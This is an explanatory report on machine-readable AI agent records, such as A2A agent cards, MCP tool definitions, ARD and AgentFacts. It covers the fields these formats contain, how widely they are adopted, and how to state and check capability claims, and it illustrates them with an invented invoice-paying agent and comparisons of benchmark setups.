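# Machine-readable descriptions of AI agents: capability, reliability and risk fields, how to check them, and who should write them

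## What an agent record is and who relies on it

An agent record is a structured description of an AI agent that other software can read. It lists who offers the agent, what the agent does and how to reach it. An AI agent is an AI model joined to software and tools that let it carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Records matter because programs increasingly choose which agent to give a task to, and they choose by reading several agents' records.

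Suppose a furniture maker has a supplier's invoice to pay. Its finance system runs an orchestrator, an agent that delegates tasks to other agents. The orchestrator fetches the records of a few agents that handle invoices, reads them, chooses an agent and sends it the invoice. Agent2Agent (A2A) is one open protocol for this kind of delegation, and its record is a small data file called the agent card. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, note that an orchestrator can fetch a card, parse it and decide whether to use the agent "all without human review".

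So far, orchestrators seem to choose among unfamiliar agents on the open web only rarely, though it is hard to tell how often. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains for public agent cards and found 310. That count misses cards in private catalogues, and Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers, that more than 150 organisations support A2A.

### An invented example: the invoice agent

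A small company, Larkfield, sells an agent that reads supplier invoices and pays them. Larkfield is the developer because it builds the agent and offers it to others. It rents the underlying AI model from a large lab and wrote the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a budget. A furniture maker that uses the agent is the deployer, and it gives the agent access to an invoice inbox and a bank account. A registry, a searchable catalogue of agent records, might list Larkfield's agent beside its competitors. An independent evaluator is anyone other than these two companies who tests the agent, such as an audit firm that feeds it a few hundred invoices, some of them forged.

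Larkfield's first attempt at a record is bare:

```
name:        Larkfield Invoice Agent
provider:    Larkfield
description: Reads supplier invoices and pays them.
```

Whether this product counts as an agent depends on the definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 deployed systems, required four properties. A system had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input, pursue high-level goals (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), have write access to a computer, and adapt to new tasks. Larkfield's agent would probably fail the last test, because it does one job. But a narrow agent can still send money to the wrong account, so a looser definition that includes such agents is more useful for records.

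### From discovery to invocation

In A2A, the orchestrator first has to find some agent cards. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows three routes: a fixed address on the agent's own domain, a search in a registry, or a card that someone configured in advance. The project's discovery guide, *Agent Discovery in A2A*, gives no standard way to query a registry, and it lets a registry return different cards to different clients depending on their identity and permissions. So whoever runs the registry or wrote the configuration has usually narrowed the choice of agents before a model reads any cards.

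Next the orchestrator requests each card, or reuses a stored copy, and places the card's free text in its model's context window, the text a model works from when it produces an answer. This puts a stranger's description of a product alongside the orchestrator's own instructions, which makes attacks through card text possible. The model then decides, and A2A does not specify how. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found no binding guidance in the specification on whether to trust a card, beyond checking its format.

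Once the orchestrator has picked Larkfield's agent, it takes the first connection method on the card's ordered list that it supports, obtains any login credentials the card calls for through a separate channel, and sends a message with the invoice. The agent either replies directly or opens a task with an identifier, and the task moves through defined states until it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The agent can pause the task to ask for missing information or for authorisation, for example when the bank wants a human to approve the payment. At the end, the agent returns the result, here a payment confirmation.

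Ghumare explains that A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the orchestrator never sees its tools, memory, model or plan. The orchestrator gets only a card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through. Before the first job, the card may be the only information it has about the agent.

Choosing a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol by which a model finds and calls external tools, is a smaller decision. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client application asks a connected server for its list of tools, the model selects one from the names and descriptions, and the client makes the call and hands the result back to the model. The furniture maker's own model keeps hold of the plan and sees what comes back from each call. With A2A it gives the plan away too. (Since the July 2026 revision a client can also ask a server for its capabilities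 before doing anything else, although Model Context Protocol (2026) does not require it.)

MCP is also more explicit than A2A about distrust. Its specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. It also requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. These annotations include yes-or-no hints, such as whether a tool only reads data. A2A's pause for authorisation comes after the orchestrator has picked an agent and sent it the work.

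One job can involve both protocols. Larkfield's agent may receive the invoice through A2A and then use MCP to call an accounting tool and a banking tool. Neither tool is visible to the orchestrator unless Larkfield lists it in the record.

### Who reads the record

According to specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, a summary of a draft standard for advertising agents, an orchestrator needs to find an agent that can do the job, choose among the candidates, and know whether a connection would be safe. Agent cards handle the first of these well. For the second, the orchestrator depends heavily on text that the developer wrote to get the agent chosen. Ghumare advises programmers that the sample requests listed under a skill are "closer to product copy than to documentation". On safety, a card offers login methods, an optional signature and little else. An orchestrator trying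 to pay an invoice in euros would benefit from knowing which currencies each agent handles, its error rate and the largest payment it can make, preferably as values that can be compared across candidates.

An organisation buying or running agents has more time and more at stake. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and surveyed 370 executives. The interviewees wanted to start with an inventory of agents and their owners. For each agent, they wanted a card listing its developer and deployer, the tools and other agents it interacts with, its level of autonomy, and evidence of least privilege (that the agent can reach only the data and tools its task needs). In the survey, 80.2% rated automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. Elsayed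 and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so their findings may overstate demand for governance features. A record can also only show a buyer whether a safeguard exists, not supply one.

Authorities need to understand a whole market rather than choose an agent to hire. Staufer and colleagues list basic questions that researchers and policymakers cannot clearly answer: who develops the most impactful agents, in which domains people deploy them, what processes and resources go into building them, how developers evaluate them, and what guardrails the agents have. A financial regulator might want to know how many agents can move money and who is responsible for each one. For that purpose, consistency matters more than detail, so a thousand records with the same ten fields would be more useful than fifty excellent essays.

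A single file may not be able to serve all of these readers. The orchestrator needs a few short values, while the buyer's security team wants everything, including details that Larkfield would rather not publish.

### From datasheets to agent records

The idea of a standard description comes from electronics, where every component ships with a datasheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed datasheets for AI training data. A dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is good for.

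Model cards followed the same year. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record of its intended uses, its out-of-scope uses, and its measured performance. Performance would be broken down by groups of people and by conditions, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for one of them. The format became widely used. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, which suggests that at least some people read them.

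System cards extended documentation from the model to the system around it. Staufer and colleagues list them with factsheets, audit cards, safety cases and many other related documents, and conclude that nothing comparable exists for agents except the entries in their own index and its 2024 predecessor. They don't list A2A's agent card, which is reasonable because its main purpose is to connect two programs. Staufer and colleagues also call their index entries "agent cards", and Elsayed and Jones use the same term for their prototype. Below, "agent card" always means the A2A file.

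The older documents differ from agent records because people wrote them for other people to read. Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the work, because they wanted creators to stop and think. An MCP tool annotation is a yes-or-no answer by design. Elsayed and Jones want software to generate the cards by pulling permissions and architecture from the platforms where agents run, so that the cards stay accurate. Automation seems clearly right for a list of permissions that changes every few weeks, but a person still has to think through a field such as "do not use this agent for payroll".

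### Why a model card is not enough

A model without tools proposes steps that the user must carry out, so the user becomes "its hands", as Granados (2026) puts it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. Harm from a chatbot therefore often depends on a person acting on its output. Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent can cause harm directly. The model card for the model inside Larkfield's agent might usefully report how accurately the model reads figures off a scanned page, but it would not cover whether the agent can add a new payee.

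An agent's tools determine what happens when its model makes a mistake. A model that misreads a figure will produce a bad draft if its tool only drafts payments, but the same model will send the money if its tool executes them.

Permissions are harder to document because the deployer sets them, so a developer alone cannot write a complete record of an agent in use. In companies, agents usually run with the access rights of whoever created them, according to Elsayed and Jones. One of their interviewees, who works in healthcare governance, described how a colleague with no clearance for patient data could reach it through an agent built by someone who had clearance. The furniture maker could make the same mistake. If the finance director sets up the invoice agent under her own account, a warehouse clerk who asks it about a delivery may also be able to see payroll data. Larkfield could not have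 included that access in its record, because the agent would get it only when the director connected her account.

Memory makes an agent's behaviour depend on its history. For example, an agent might remember that a supplier's change of bank details was approved in March and act on that in June. An evaluator who tests a copy with an empty memory will never see this behaviour. The agent's autonomy determines how long an error lasts. Someone who reads a weekly summary instead of approving each payment can't stop a wrong one and can only try to get the money back.

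### Identity, claim and evidence

Readers of a record need to distinguish who the agent is, what someone claims about it, and what evidence supports the claim. The technology for identifying agents is the most mature of the three, which makes it tempting to treat proof of identity as a substitute for the other two.

A2A developers can sign their cards cryptographically, which lets a client check that nobody has altered a card and that it comes from the provider it names. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that a correctly signed card can still contain deceptive claims about what the agent does. If Larkfield signs the sentence "Reads supplier invoices and pays them", the orchestrator can use the signature to verify that Larkfield wrote the sentence, but not that the agent pays the right supplier.

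That sentence is a self-declared claim, meaning that only the developer vouches for it. Skills on an agent card are also self-declared, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the A2A data types, describes a skill as "largely a descriptive concept". A few claims are more reliable because software can check them during normal use. When an MCP tool declares the format of its output, for instance, the client can compare every result with the declaration. This check would catch a payment confirmation with no amount in it, but not one for €4,100 when the invoice was for €1,400.

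To check the record's claims, the furniture maker needs evidence from outside it: test results, a history of past payments, or an inspection by someone competent. Gebru and colleagues wrote in the original proposal that datasheets do not verify or prove what a dataset contains. An agent record can do somewhat better by pointing to an attestation, a signed statement by a named party that a specific claim about the agent is true. For example, the audit firm might attest that the agent rejected 48 of 50 forged invoices on a given date. The reader would then need to know who the audit firm is, who paid it, and whether Larkfield has changed the agent since. Larkfield's three-line record does not yet include any evidence.

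## The formats in use and the fields they contain

An orchestrator needs Larkfield's three lines in a format it can parse. The most established format for whole agents, the A2A agent card, has no dedicated fields for performance or risk. Most formats that do have such fields are proposals.

### The A2A agent card

Ghumare dates the final text of A2A version 1.0 to 12 March 2026. In August the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. A version 1.0 card has 14 fields, according to Google Cloud's reference for the A2A data types, and eight of them are compulsory:

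- `name`: a readable name for the agent.
- `description`: what the agent is for.
- `supportedInterfaces`: an ordered list of ways to connect. Each has a web address, a transport method and the version of A2A it uses.
- `version`: the developer's own version number for the agent.
- `capabilities`: which optional features of the protocol the agent supports.
- `defaultInputModes`: the types of file or data the agent accepts.
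- `defaultOutputModes`: the types it returns.
- `skills`: a list of things the agent does. Each skill needs an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords, and can include sample requests.

The other six are optional:

- `provider`: the name and website of the organisation behind the agent.
- `documentationUrl`: a link to further documentation.
- `securitySchemes`: the login methods the agent accepts.
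- `securityRequirements`: which of those methods a client has to use.
- `signatures`: cryptographic signatures over the card.
- `iconUrl`: a link to a picture.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues class four fields as free text that a language model reads: `name`, `description`, `skills` and `provider`. This list is slightly too narrow, because login methods and protocol extensions can also have written descriptions, and an orchestrator that gives its model the whole card includes those too. The text is usually short. For more than 95% of the 310 public cards in their study, the fields that matter for choosing an agent fit into 6 kilobytes, or roughly a thousand words.

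A2A's `capabilities` field is easy to misread, because what the agent can do for a customer goes under `skills`. `capabilities` covers whether the agent supports features such as streaming partial results or notifying the client when a task changes state. Ghumare calls it "a promise, not a wish list", because an agent that doesn't declare notifications has to return an error when a client asks for them. A2A has no such rule for `skills`.

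One of the `capabilities` settings indicates that clients that log in can fetch an extended card. Larkfield could use the extended card for details that its customers need but its competitors shouldn't see.

Older versions of A2A made stronger claims about skills. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a reference for the card before version 1.0, describes skills as actions the agent is "highly likely to succeed at" and says that clients should have confidence in the agent's ability to perform them reliably. The version 1.0 reference drops the word "highly" and the sentence about confidence. The change seems sensible, because neither version of the card gives clients any figures to base such confidence on.

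### A card for the invoice agent

Larkfield's record, rewritten as an agent card, might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Larkfield Invoice Agent",
  "description": "Reads supplier invoices and pays them.",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Larkfield",
    "url": "https://larkfield.example"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://agent.larkfield.example/a2a",
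      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "pushNotifications": true },
  "defaultInputModes": ["application/pdf"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "securitySchemes": {
    "token": { "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" } }
  },
  "securityRequirements": [
    { "schemes": { "token": { "list": [] } } }
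  ],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "pay-invoice",
      "name": "Pay a supplier invoice",
      "description": "Finds the payee, amount and due date, then pays by bank transfer.",
      "tags": ["invoices", "payments"],
      "examples": ["Pay the attached invoice on its due date."]
    }
  ]
}
```

The card has all eight required fields, and its interface and skill have the parts that specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists as required. An orchestrator can work out from the card where to send an invoice, that the invoice should be a PDF, and that an access token is needed to send it.

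The card still lacks the currencies, error rate and payment limit that would help an orchestrator compare candidates. It also doesn't show whether a person approves a payment before it is sent, or whether anyone outside Larkfield has tested the agent. The version number, 2.3.0, doesn't identify the AI model the agent runs on or show whether Larkfield has changed the model since 2.2.0. The card has no expiry date.

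Larkfield could put some of this in the description, for example "handles euros and sterling up to 5,000". A language model could probably interpret that, but ordinary software couldn't reliably compare it with a competitor's description, and A2A doesn't require the competitor to mention a limit.

An A2A card can add structured fields by declaring extensions under `capabilities`, each with an identifier and its own parameters. Larkfield could define an extension with a maximum payment and a list of currencies. An orchestrator would have to support that extension to use these fields, so it would help only once several developers adopted the same one. Larkfield could mark the extension as required, but then clients that don't support it couldn't properly use the agent.

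Cards can also lose fields before they reach the reader. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a different reference page with the same title, defines a card with only the name, description, interfaces, version and skills. A system that stores cards in this form keeps the developer's sales text but has no field for the provider or the signatures.

### MCP tool definitions

An MCP tool definition describes one function that a model can call. It has a name, a description in free text and a schema for the input, and it can add a schema for the output and the annotations mentioned earlier. The banking tool behind Larkfield's agent might have this definition:

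```json
{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "description": "Sends a bank transfer to a supplier.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payee": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "maximum": 5000 },
      "currency": { "type": "string", "enum": ["EUR", "GBP"] }
    },
    "required": ["payee", "amount", "currency"]
  }
}
```

The tool's schema is more useful than the agent card in one respect, which is that a program can read the tool's limits from it. If the tool takes payments of up to 5,000 in two currencies, the program can reject a payment of 6,000 before calling anything. An orchestrator could compare such values across candidates without using a language model.

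But these limits apply to the tool, and Larkfield's agent may have stricter ones. The schema also can't show whether the agent will fill in the right payee. The definition doesn't name the company behind the tool, so a client has to get the name from its connection to the server.

Some developers already use agent cards to advertise MCP servers. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, examined the ten cards that passed a format check in July 2026. Two of them, from the software company Pydantic and from Phish.in, an archive of the band Phish's concerts, pointed to MCP servers. Lane thinks developers mainly want a standard file for describing their service, and the protocol matters little to them. If so, good capability and risk fields would be useful even if A2A fades.

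### Agentic Resource Discovery

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is a proposed way to search for agents and tools across many companies. A company publishes a catalogue file on its own domain, with an entry for each agent or tool. Search services collect these files. A client then sends a search service a description of its task and gets back a ranked list. *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, the project's introduction, names GitHub's Agent Finder and Hugging Face's Discover as two such services. ARD does not handle the connection to the chosen agent or tool, which the client makes through A2A, MCP or another protocol.

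The case for this design is that context windows are limited. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) notes that most models currently choose tools by loading every description into the context window, which won't work for thousands of agents. A search service can narrow the list before the model chooses. It can also use information that a model rarely sees, such as who published the agent and how people use it.

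An ARD entry has an identifier based on the publisher's domain and can include a description and sample queries that it should match. It can also link to an existing agent card or MCP record. Larkfield's entry might contain the query "pay this supplier invoice" and a link to the card above. A client that followed the link would find the same gaps.

ARD adds a place for evidence. specification.website describes an optional trust manifest, a block in the catalogue file that can hold a verifiable identity, attestations and a signature. Larkfield could use it to publish the audit firm's statement about forged invoices. The best catalogue file that API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) found came from the computer vision company Roboflow. It included an attestation for SOC 2, a type of audit that covers a company's internal controls. The attestation is evidence of how Roboflow runs its systems, not of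 how well a given agent performs.

The current version also lets an entry use terms from other vocabularies. Someone could define terms for error rates and payment limits, and publishers could adopt them without changing ARD. Bu, Guha and Smith do not specify which vocabularies search services will recognise, so a publisher cannot be sure that anyone will read the extra terms.

ARD is still at an early stage. API Evangelist dates the first public draft, version 0.9, to 28 May 2026 and says its three authors are from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face. Version 0.91 followed on 26 August, with the status "Proposal". At the end of July, API Evangelist looked for catalogue files on 37,751 reachable domains and found nine publishers. Four passed the project's own test tool, and none conformed fully to both ARD and the catalogue format it builds on. Two of the failures came from identifiers that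 followed an earlier form of the draft. Only two of the eleven organisations that ARD lists as contributors had published a file.

### The Open Agentic Schema Framework and an internet draft

The Open Agentic Schema Framework (OASF) comes from AGNTCY, an open-source project that Cisco started. Its main contribution is a shared, numbered taxonomy from which developers pick their agents' skills, whereas A2A lets developers describe skills in their own words. Two invoice agents that do the same job would then have the same skill code, so one search would find both.

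The rest of an OASF record gives the agent's name, version and authors, its field of use, and where to get it. Optional modules can hold other data, including an A2A card. A skill code leaves out how large an invoice the agent can handle and how often it makes mistakes. A developer could add these figures in a module but doesn't have to.

Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* sorts discovery formats into released specifications, official previews, open-source schemas and individual internet drafts. It lists A2A cards as a released specification and OASF as an open-source schema. Anyone can adopt OASF, but it isn't a formal standard.

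The Agent Capability and Profile Model has the weakest status of the formats here because it is an individual internet draft. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. These drafts have no formal standing there and expire after six months unless their authors renew them. A buyer could reasonably borrow ideas from such a draft, but shouldn't require compliance with it in a contract.

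### Two documents called AgentFacts

In June 2025 Jared Grogan published *AgentFacts*, a proposal for a much fuller record that companies could use to vet agents from outside suppliers. It has ten categories. For the invoice agent, they might contain the following:

- **Core identity:** the agent's name, identifier and version.
- **Baseline model:** the AI model that Larkfield rents.
- **Classification:** what kind of agent this is.
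- **Capabilities:** reading invoices and making bank transfers.
- **Authentication and permissions:** how clients log in, and what the agent may access.
- **Compliance and regulation:** the payment and data protection rules that Larkfield claims to meet.
- **Performance and reputation:** error rates, response times and customers' experience.
- **Supply chain:** the outside components that the agent depends on, such as the accounting tool.
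- **Verification:** who has checked which claims. Grogan wants different authorities to sign different parts of the record.
- **Extensibility:** room for further fields.

The baseline model and the supply chain are useful additions because an A2A card has no field for either. If the lab found a flaw in the model it supplies to Larkfield, a furniture maker with this record would know that its invoice agent might be affected.

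But a category doesn't specify which measure to report. If Larkfield reports the share of invoices it paid correctly and a competitor reports how often its server was online, both have filled in "performance", and an orchestrator still can't compare them.

NANDA, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab, has its own schema, which is also called AgentFacts. NANDA's 2025 design uses it in a lookup with two steps:

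1. The client looks up the agent's name in the NANDA index. The index returns a small signed record with the agent's identifier, the address of its AgentFacts file, and a time limit after which the client should look it up again.
2. The client fetches the AgentFacts file from that address. The file describes what the agent does and where to send it work.

This keeps the index small and stable, because the details that change often are in the separate file. If Larkfield moved its agent to a new server, it would edit only its own file. The index record can also give a second address for the facts, on a server that Larkfield doesn't run, so a client can read them without Larkfield knowing.

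NANDA's schema is more specific than Grogan's categories. It has fields for response time, availability, error rate, the date of the last audit, the auditor's name, and a certification with an expiry date. An orchestrator could use these fields to filter agents, but a single error rate would mean little unless the reader knew which tasks it covered.

The two documents share a name and a goal: both try to add outside evidence to a developer's own claims. But their fields and structure differ, so a file written for one won't work with software written for the other. A buyer whose supplier advertises "AgentFacts support" should ask which one the supplier means.

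NANDA's plans also seem to have shifted. *A global switchboard for the agentic web*, a later NANDA design, introduces no new schema and uses the AI Catalog format for its index records, as ARD does for its catalogue files. NANDA's index finds the discovery system that can handle an identifier and sends the client to it. That system could still direct the client to an AgentFacts file, but the file is now one option among several.

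### Where the gaps are

The table compares the formats by their dedicated fields. Free text could contain almost anything, so it doesn't count towards the last four columns.

| Format | Identity | Interface | Skills | Measured performance | Risk | Evidence | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card 1.0 | Name; optional provider and signature | Yes | Free text and keywords | No | No | No | No |
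| MCP tool definition | Tool name only | Input schema; optional output schema | One function | No | Optional hints | No | No |
| ARD entry | Identifier based on a domain | Link to another record | Description and sample queries | Only through added terms | Only through added terms | Optional attestations | Only through added terms |
| OASF record | Name and authors | Yes | Codes from a shared list | Only through modules | Only through modules | Only through modules | No |
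| AgentFacts (Grogan) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, as a category | Partly, under compliance | Yes, as a category | No separate category |
| AgentFacts (NANDA) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Audit and certification | Yes, for certification |

These formats cover risk least well. MCP's hints come closest to a dedicated risk field, but they cover only individual tools. None of the formats has a standard field for the largest loss an agent could cause or for whether someone can undo its actions.

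The lack of expiry dates is a less obvious problem. Larkfield might replace its underlying model without updating the card. Everything on the card could still be true, but any earlier test results would describe a different agent.

### How many agents publish a card

The best running count of A2A cards comes from APIs.io, a catalogue of companies that offer programming interfaces. Its software requests a card from each web host in the catalogue, including documentation sites, developer portals and MCP servers. It tries both the current standard address and the one A2A used until July 2025.

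The numbers have risen quickly:

- **July 2026:** Lane reported cards from 65 providers across 22,341 hosts. Ten were conformant, meaning that they passed every structural check.
- **16 September:** *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026) counted 226 cards, of which 160 were conformant.
- **Later in September:** *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* listed 421 providers with cards, of which 258 were conformant.
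- **November:** Lane (2026), in *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish*, referred to 934 conformant cards.

Some of the rise in conformant cards is probably real growth, but some comes from better grading. In September, APIs.io found that 52 of its 226 grades were wrong, 46 of them too harsh.

Many of the cards also don't offer an agent that anyone would want to use. Lane (2026), in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, found that most companies in a series of comparisons had a card from their documentation platform with one generic skill, which wouldn't help an orchestrator that needs to pay an invoice.

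"Conformant" is also a weaker label than it sounds. APIs.io checks only that `capabilities` is a structured object, that `skills` is a list, and that the card has a `protocolVersion`. Of the 56 cards that failed in mid-September, 53 had no `protocolVersion`. But A2A 1.0 moved that field from the top of the card into each interface. If APIs.io looks for the field only at the top, it will fail correct 1.0 cards, including Larkfield's.

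The opposite error happens too. *The A2A CLI turns any script into an agent* (2026) reports that APIs.io had counted its own card as present, but the official A2A command-line client rejected it. The card declared version 0.3 and combined two login procedures in a way that version 1.0 doesn't allow.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched far more widely but found only 310 cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. They do not explain the low number, but differences between the two methods probably explain most of the gap.

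The crawl checked only registered domains, but many companies keep their card on a separate documentation or developer host, so a search of larkfield.example would miss a card on docs.larkfield.example. APIs.io checks such hosts if they are in its catalogue. This difference may be the biggest factor, because many cards come from documentation platforms.

The crawl also applied a stricter test, requiring each card to contain all eight compulsory fields of version 1.0, including `supportedInterfaces`, which older cards generally lack. Of the 14 conformant cards with the most skills on the APIs.io list in September, ten declared version 0.3, and most of those ten would probably have failed the crawl's test.

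Two smaller differences would have the same effect. APIs.io found 36 of its 421 cards at the old address, while Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe only the current one. Their list of domains dates from March 2026, so it leaves out any domain registered later.

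## How to state what an agent can do

Larkfield could write that its agent "pays invoices", that it accepts PDF files, or that it correctly paid 46 of 50 test invoices. "Pays invoices" is a skill label, which names a kind of job but doesn't specify how well the agent does it. "Accepts PDF files" is an interface promise, which an orchestrator can check by sending a PDF and seeing whether the agent returns an error. The test result is a measured capability, which is a stated success rate on a stated set of tasks.

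Agent cards today contain labels and interface specifications, such as accepted file types. These don't help much in choosing between two invoice agents, because an agent can accept every PDF it receives and still misread half of them.

### Shared tags and matching

Labels are still useful for search, especially when developers pick them from a shared list such as OASF's numbered skills.

In the internet draft *Agent Capability and Profile Model (ACPM)* (van Bussel, 2026), an agent's definition lists the features it needs, and a profile lists the features on offer. Both use the same vocabulary of strings, such as `tool.mcp` or `memory.vector`, so ordinary software can compare the lists item by item. The profile also gives each feature a support level: native, emulated, partial or none. An explicit "none" is useful because a missing entry could just mean that nobody has checked.

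The draft's ready-made terms cover technical features, though, so Larkfield would have to invent a term for paying invoices, and a competitor might invent a different one. Larkfield would also choose its own support level. Van Bussel acknowledges this, describing profiles as "claims, not contracts". "Native" means that a feature is built in and fully supported, but it doesn't indicate how often the feature succeeds, and the format has no field for test results.

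Tags also encourage developers to overclaim, because leaving out a relevant tag removes their agent from search results and adding a doubtful one carries no penalty. Even accurate tags are coarse. Larkfield's agent might handle typed one-page invoices well and fail on handwritten ones, but both jobs would have the same code.

*OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026), a design for registering and finding agents, supports searching by capability tag but keeps discovery separate from the checks a caller makes before using an agent. Xu separates them because a description alone does not establish that an agent is fit to call. This separation seems right, because tags can produce a shortlist, but the orchestrator then needs evidence to choose from it.

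### What a capability claim has to include

"92% accurate" could be true of almost any agent on some set of tasks. For the figure to mean anything, a reader needs to know nine things about the test:

- Task set and version: which invoices the tester used, and how many.
- Model version: the exact release of the model that Larkfield rents.
- Scaffold: the version of Larkfield's own software around the model.
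- Tools: what the agent could call during the test, such as a practice bank account.
- Budget: how much time, money or computation the agent could spend on each invoice.
- Number of attempts: whether the agent got one try or several.
- Scoring method: what counted as a success, and who or what decided.
- Date: when the test took place.
- Evaluator: who ran the test, and their relationship to the developer.

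Each of these details can change the reported success rate a lot. For example, an agent that succeeds on 60% of single tries will succeed at least once in three tries about 94% of the time, if the tries are independent. Counting any success in three tries might be fair for writing code, since someone can keep the version that works, but it is useless for payments, because a later success doesn't undo an earlier wrong transfer.

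The name of a test doesn't fully specify its contents either. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point out that for its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used a version of the biology benchmark ProtocolQA with open-ended questions instead of the original multiple choice. OpenAI did this to make the test harder and more realistic, which is reasonable, but scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

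Model benchmarks leave out the scaffold more often than any other condition, and for agents it may be the most important one. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compared results for the same models in different scaffolds. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 was equally accurate in Codex and OpenClaw, but Codex was cheaper and faster. On another, CORE-Bench Hard, switching from the CORE-Agent scaffold to Claude Code made both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 cheaper to run, but it substantially raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's. There may be no scaffold that is best for every model, so a developer who swaps the model has to test the new combination.

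### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The results table of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, dated 17 November 2026. That score comes from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

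The two setups differ mainly in what the model retains, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of an earlier model. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so they still fit.

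An agent's benchmark score can depend heavily on the setup used to test it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Its official score was 7.8%. A developer could have put any of these three numbers on a card as "GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3".

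The choice of setup can also change which model scores higher. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% on the standard setup, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's table, GPT-6.2 leads 100.00% to 97.72%. The table has no column for the setup, so a program that read only those figures would pick GPT-6.2 with no indication that the ranking depends on the setup.

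An agent's score can also depend on its reasoning effort, and higher effort does not always cost more. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels. On the standard setup, it scored 62.7% at the maximum level for about $26,000, and 17.5% at the low level for about $38,000. On the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six levels. A record therefore needs both the effort setting and the cost, since neither can be inferred from the other.

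OpenAI explains that the 70.3% score measures the model's performance against a human baseline for how efficiently people use their moves, not the share of games the model solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, although humans can solve every game in the benchmark.

Both GPT-6.2 Astra figures are valid. ARC Prize uses one setup to compare models under identical conditions and the other to measure how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. For an agent record, the relevant setup is the one the customer will get. If Larkfield rented GPT-6.2 Astra and Larkfield's scaffold discarded the model's reasoning between steps, the 100% figure would be a poor guide to how well its agent performs.

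Developers have a reason to advertise the higher number. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar gap, scoring 99.9% on the adapted setup and 62.7% on the standard one. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that OpenAI based its launch claims on the 99.9%. ARC Prize, which ran the test, had no need to choose one figure and published both the same day, so readers could see the gap.

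### A tie on an index and a gap at work

A benchmark may be irrelevant to the job even when its setup is reported properly. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, with the results graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the standard on any task.

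One possible reason is that an index averages over different kinds of work. Lee breaks down the index for an earlier pair of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A buyer choosing a programming agent by the overall index alone would have picked the weaker model for the job.

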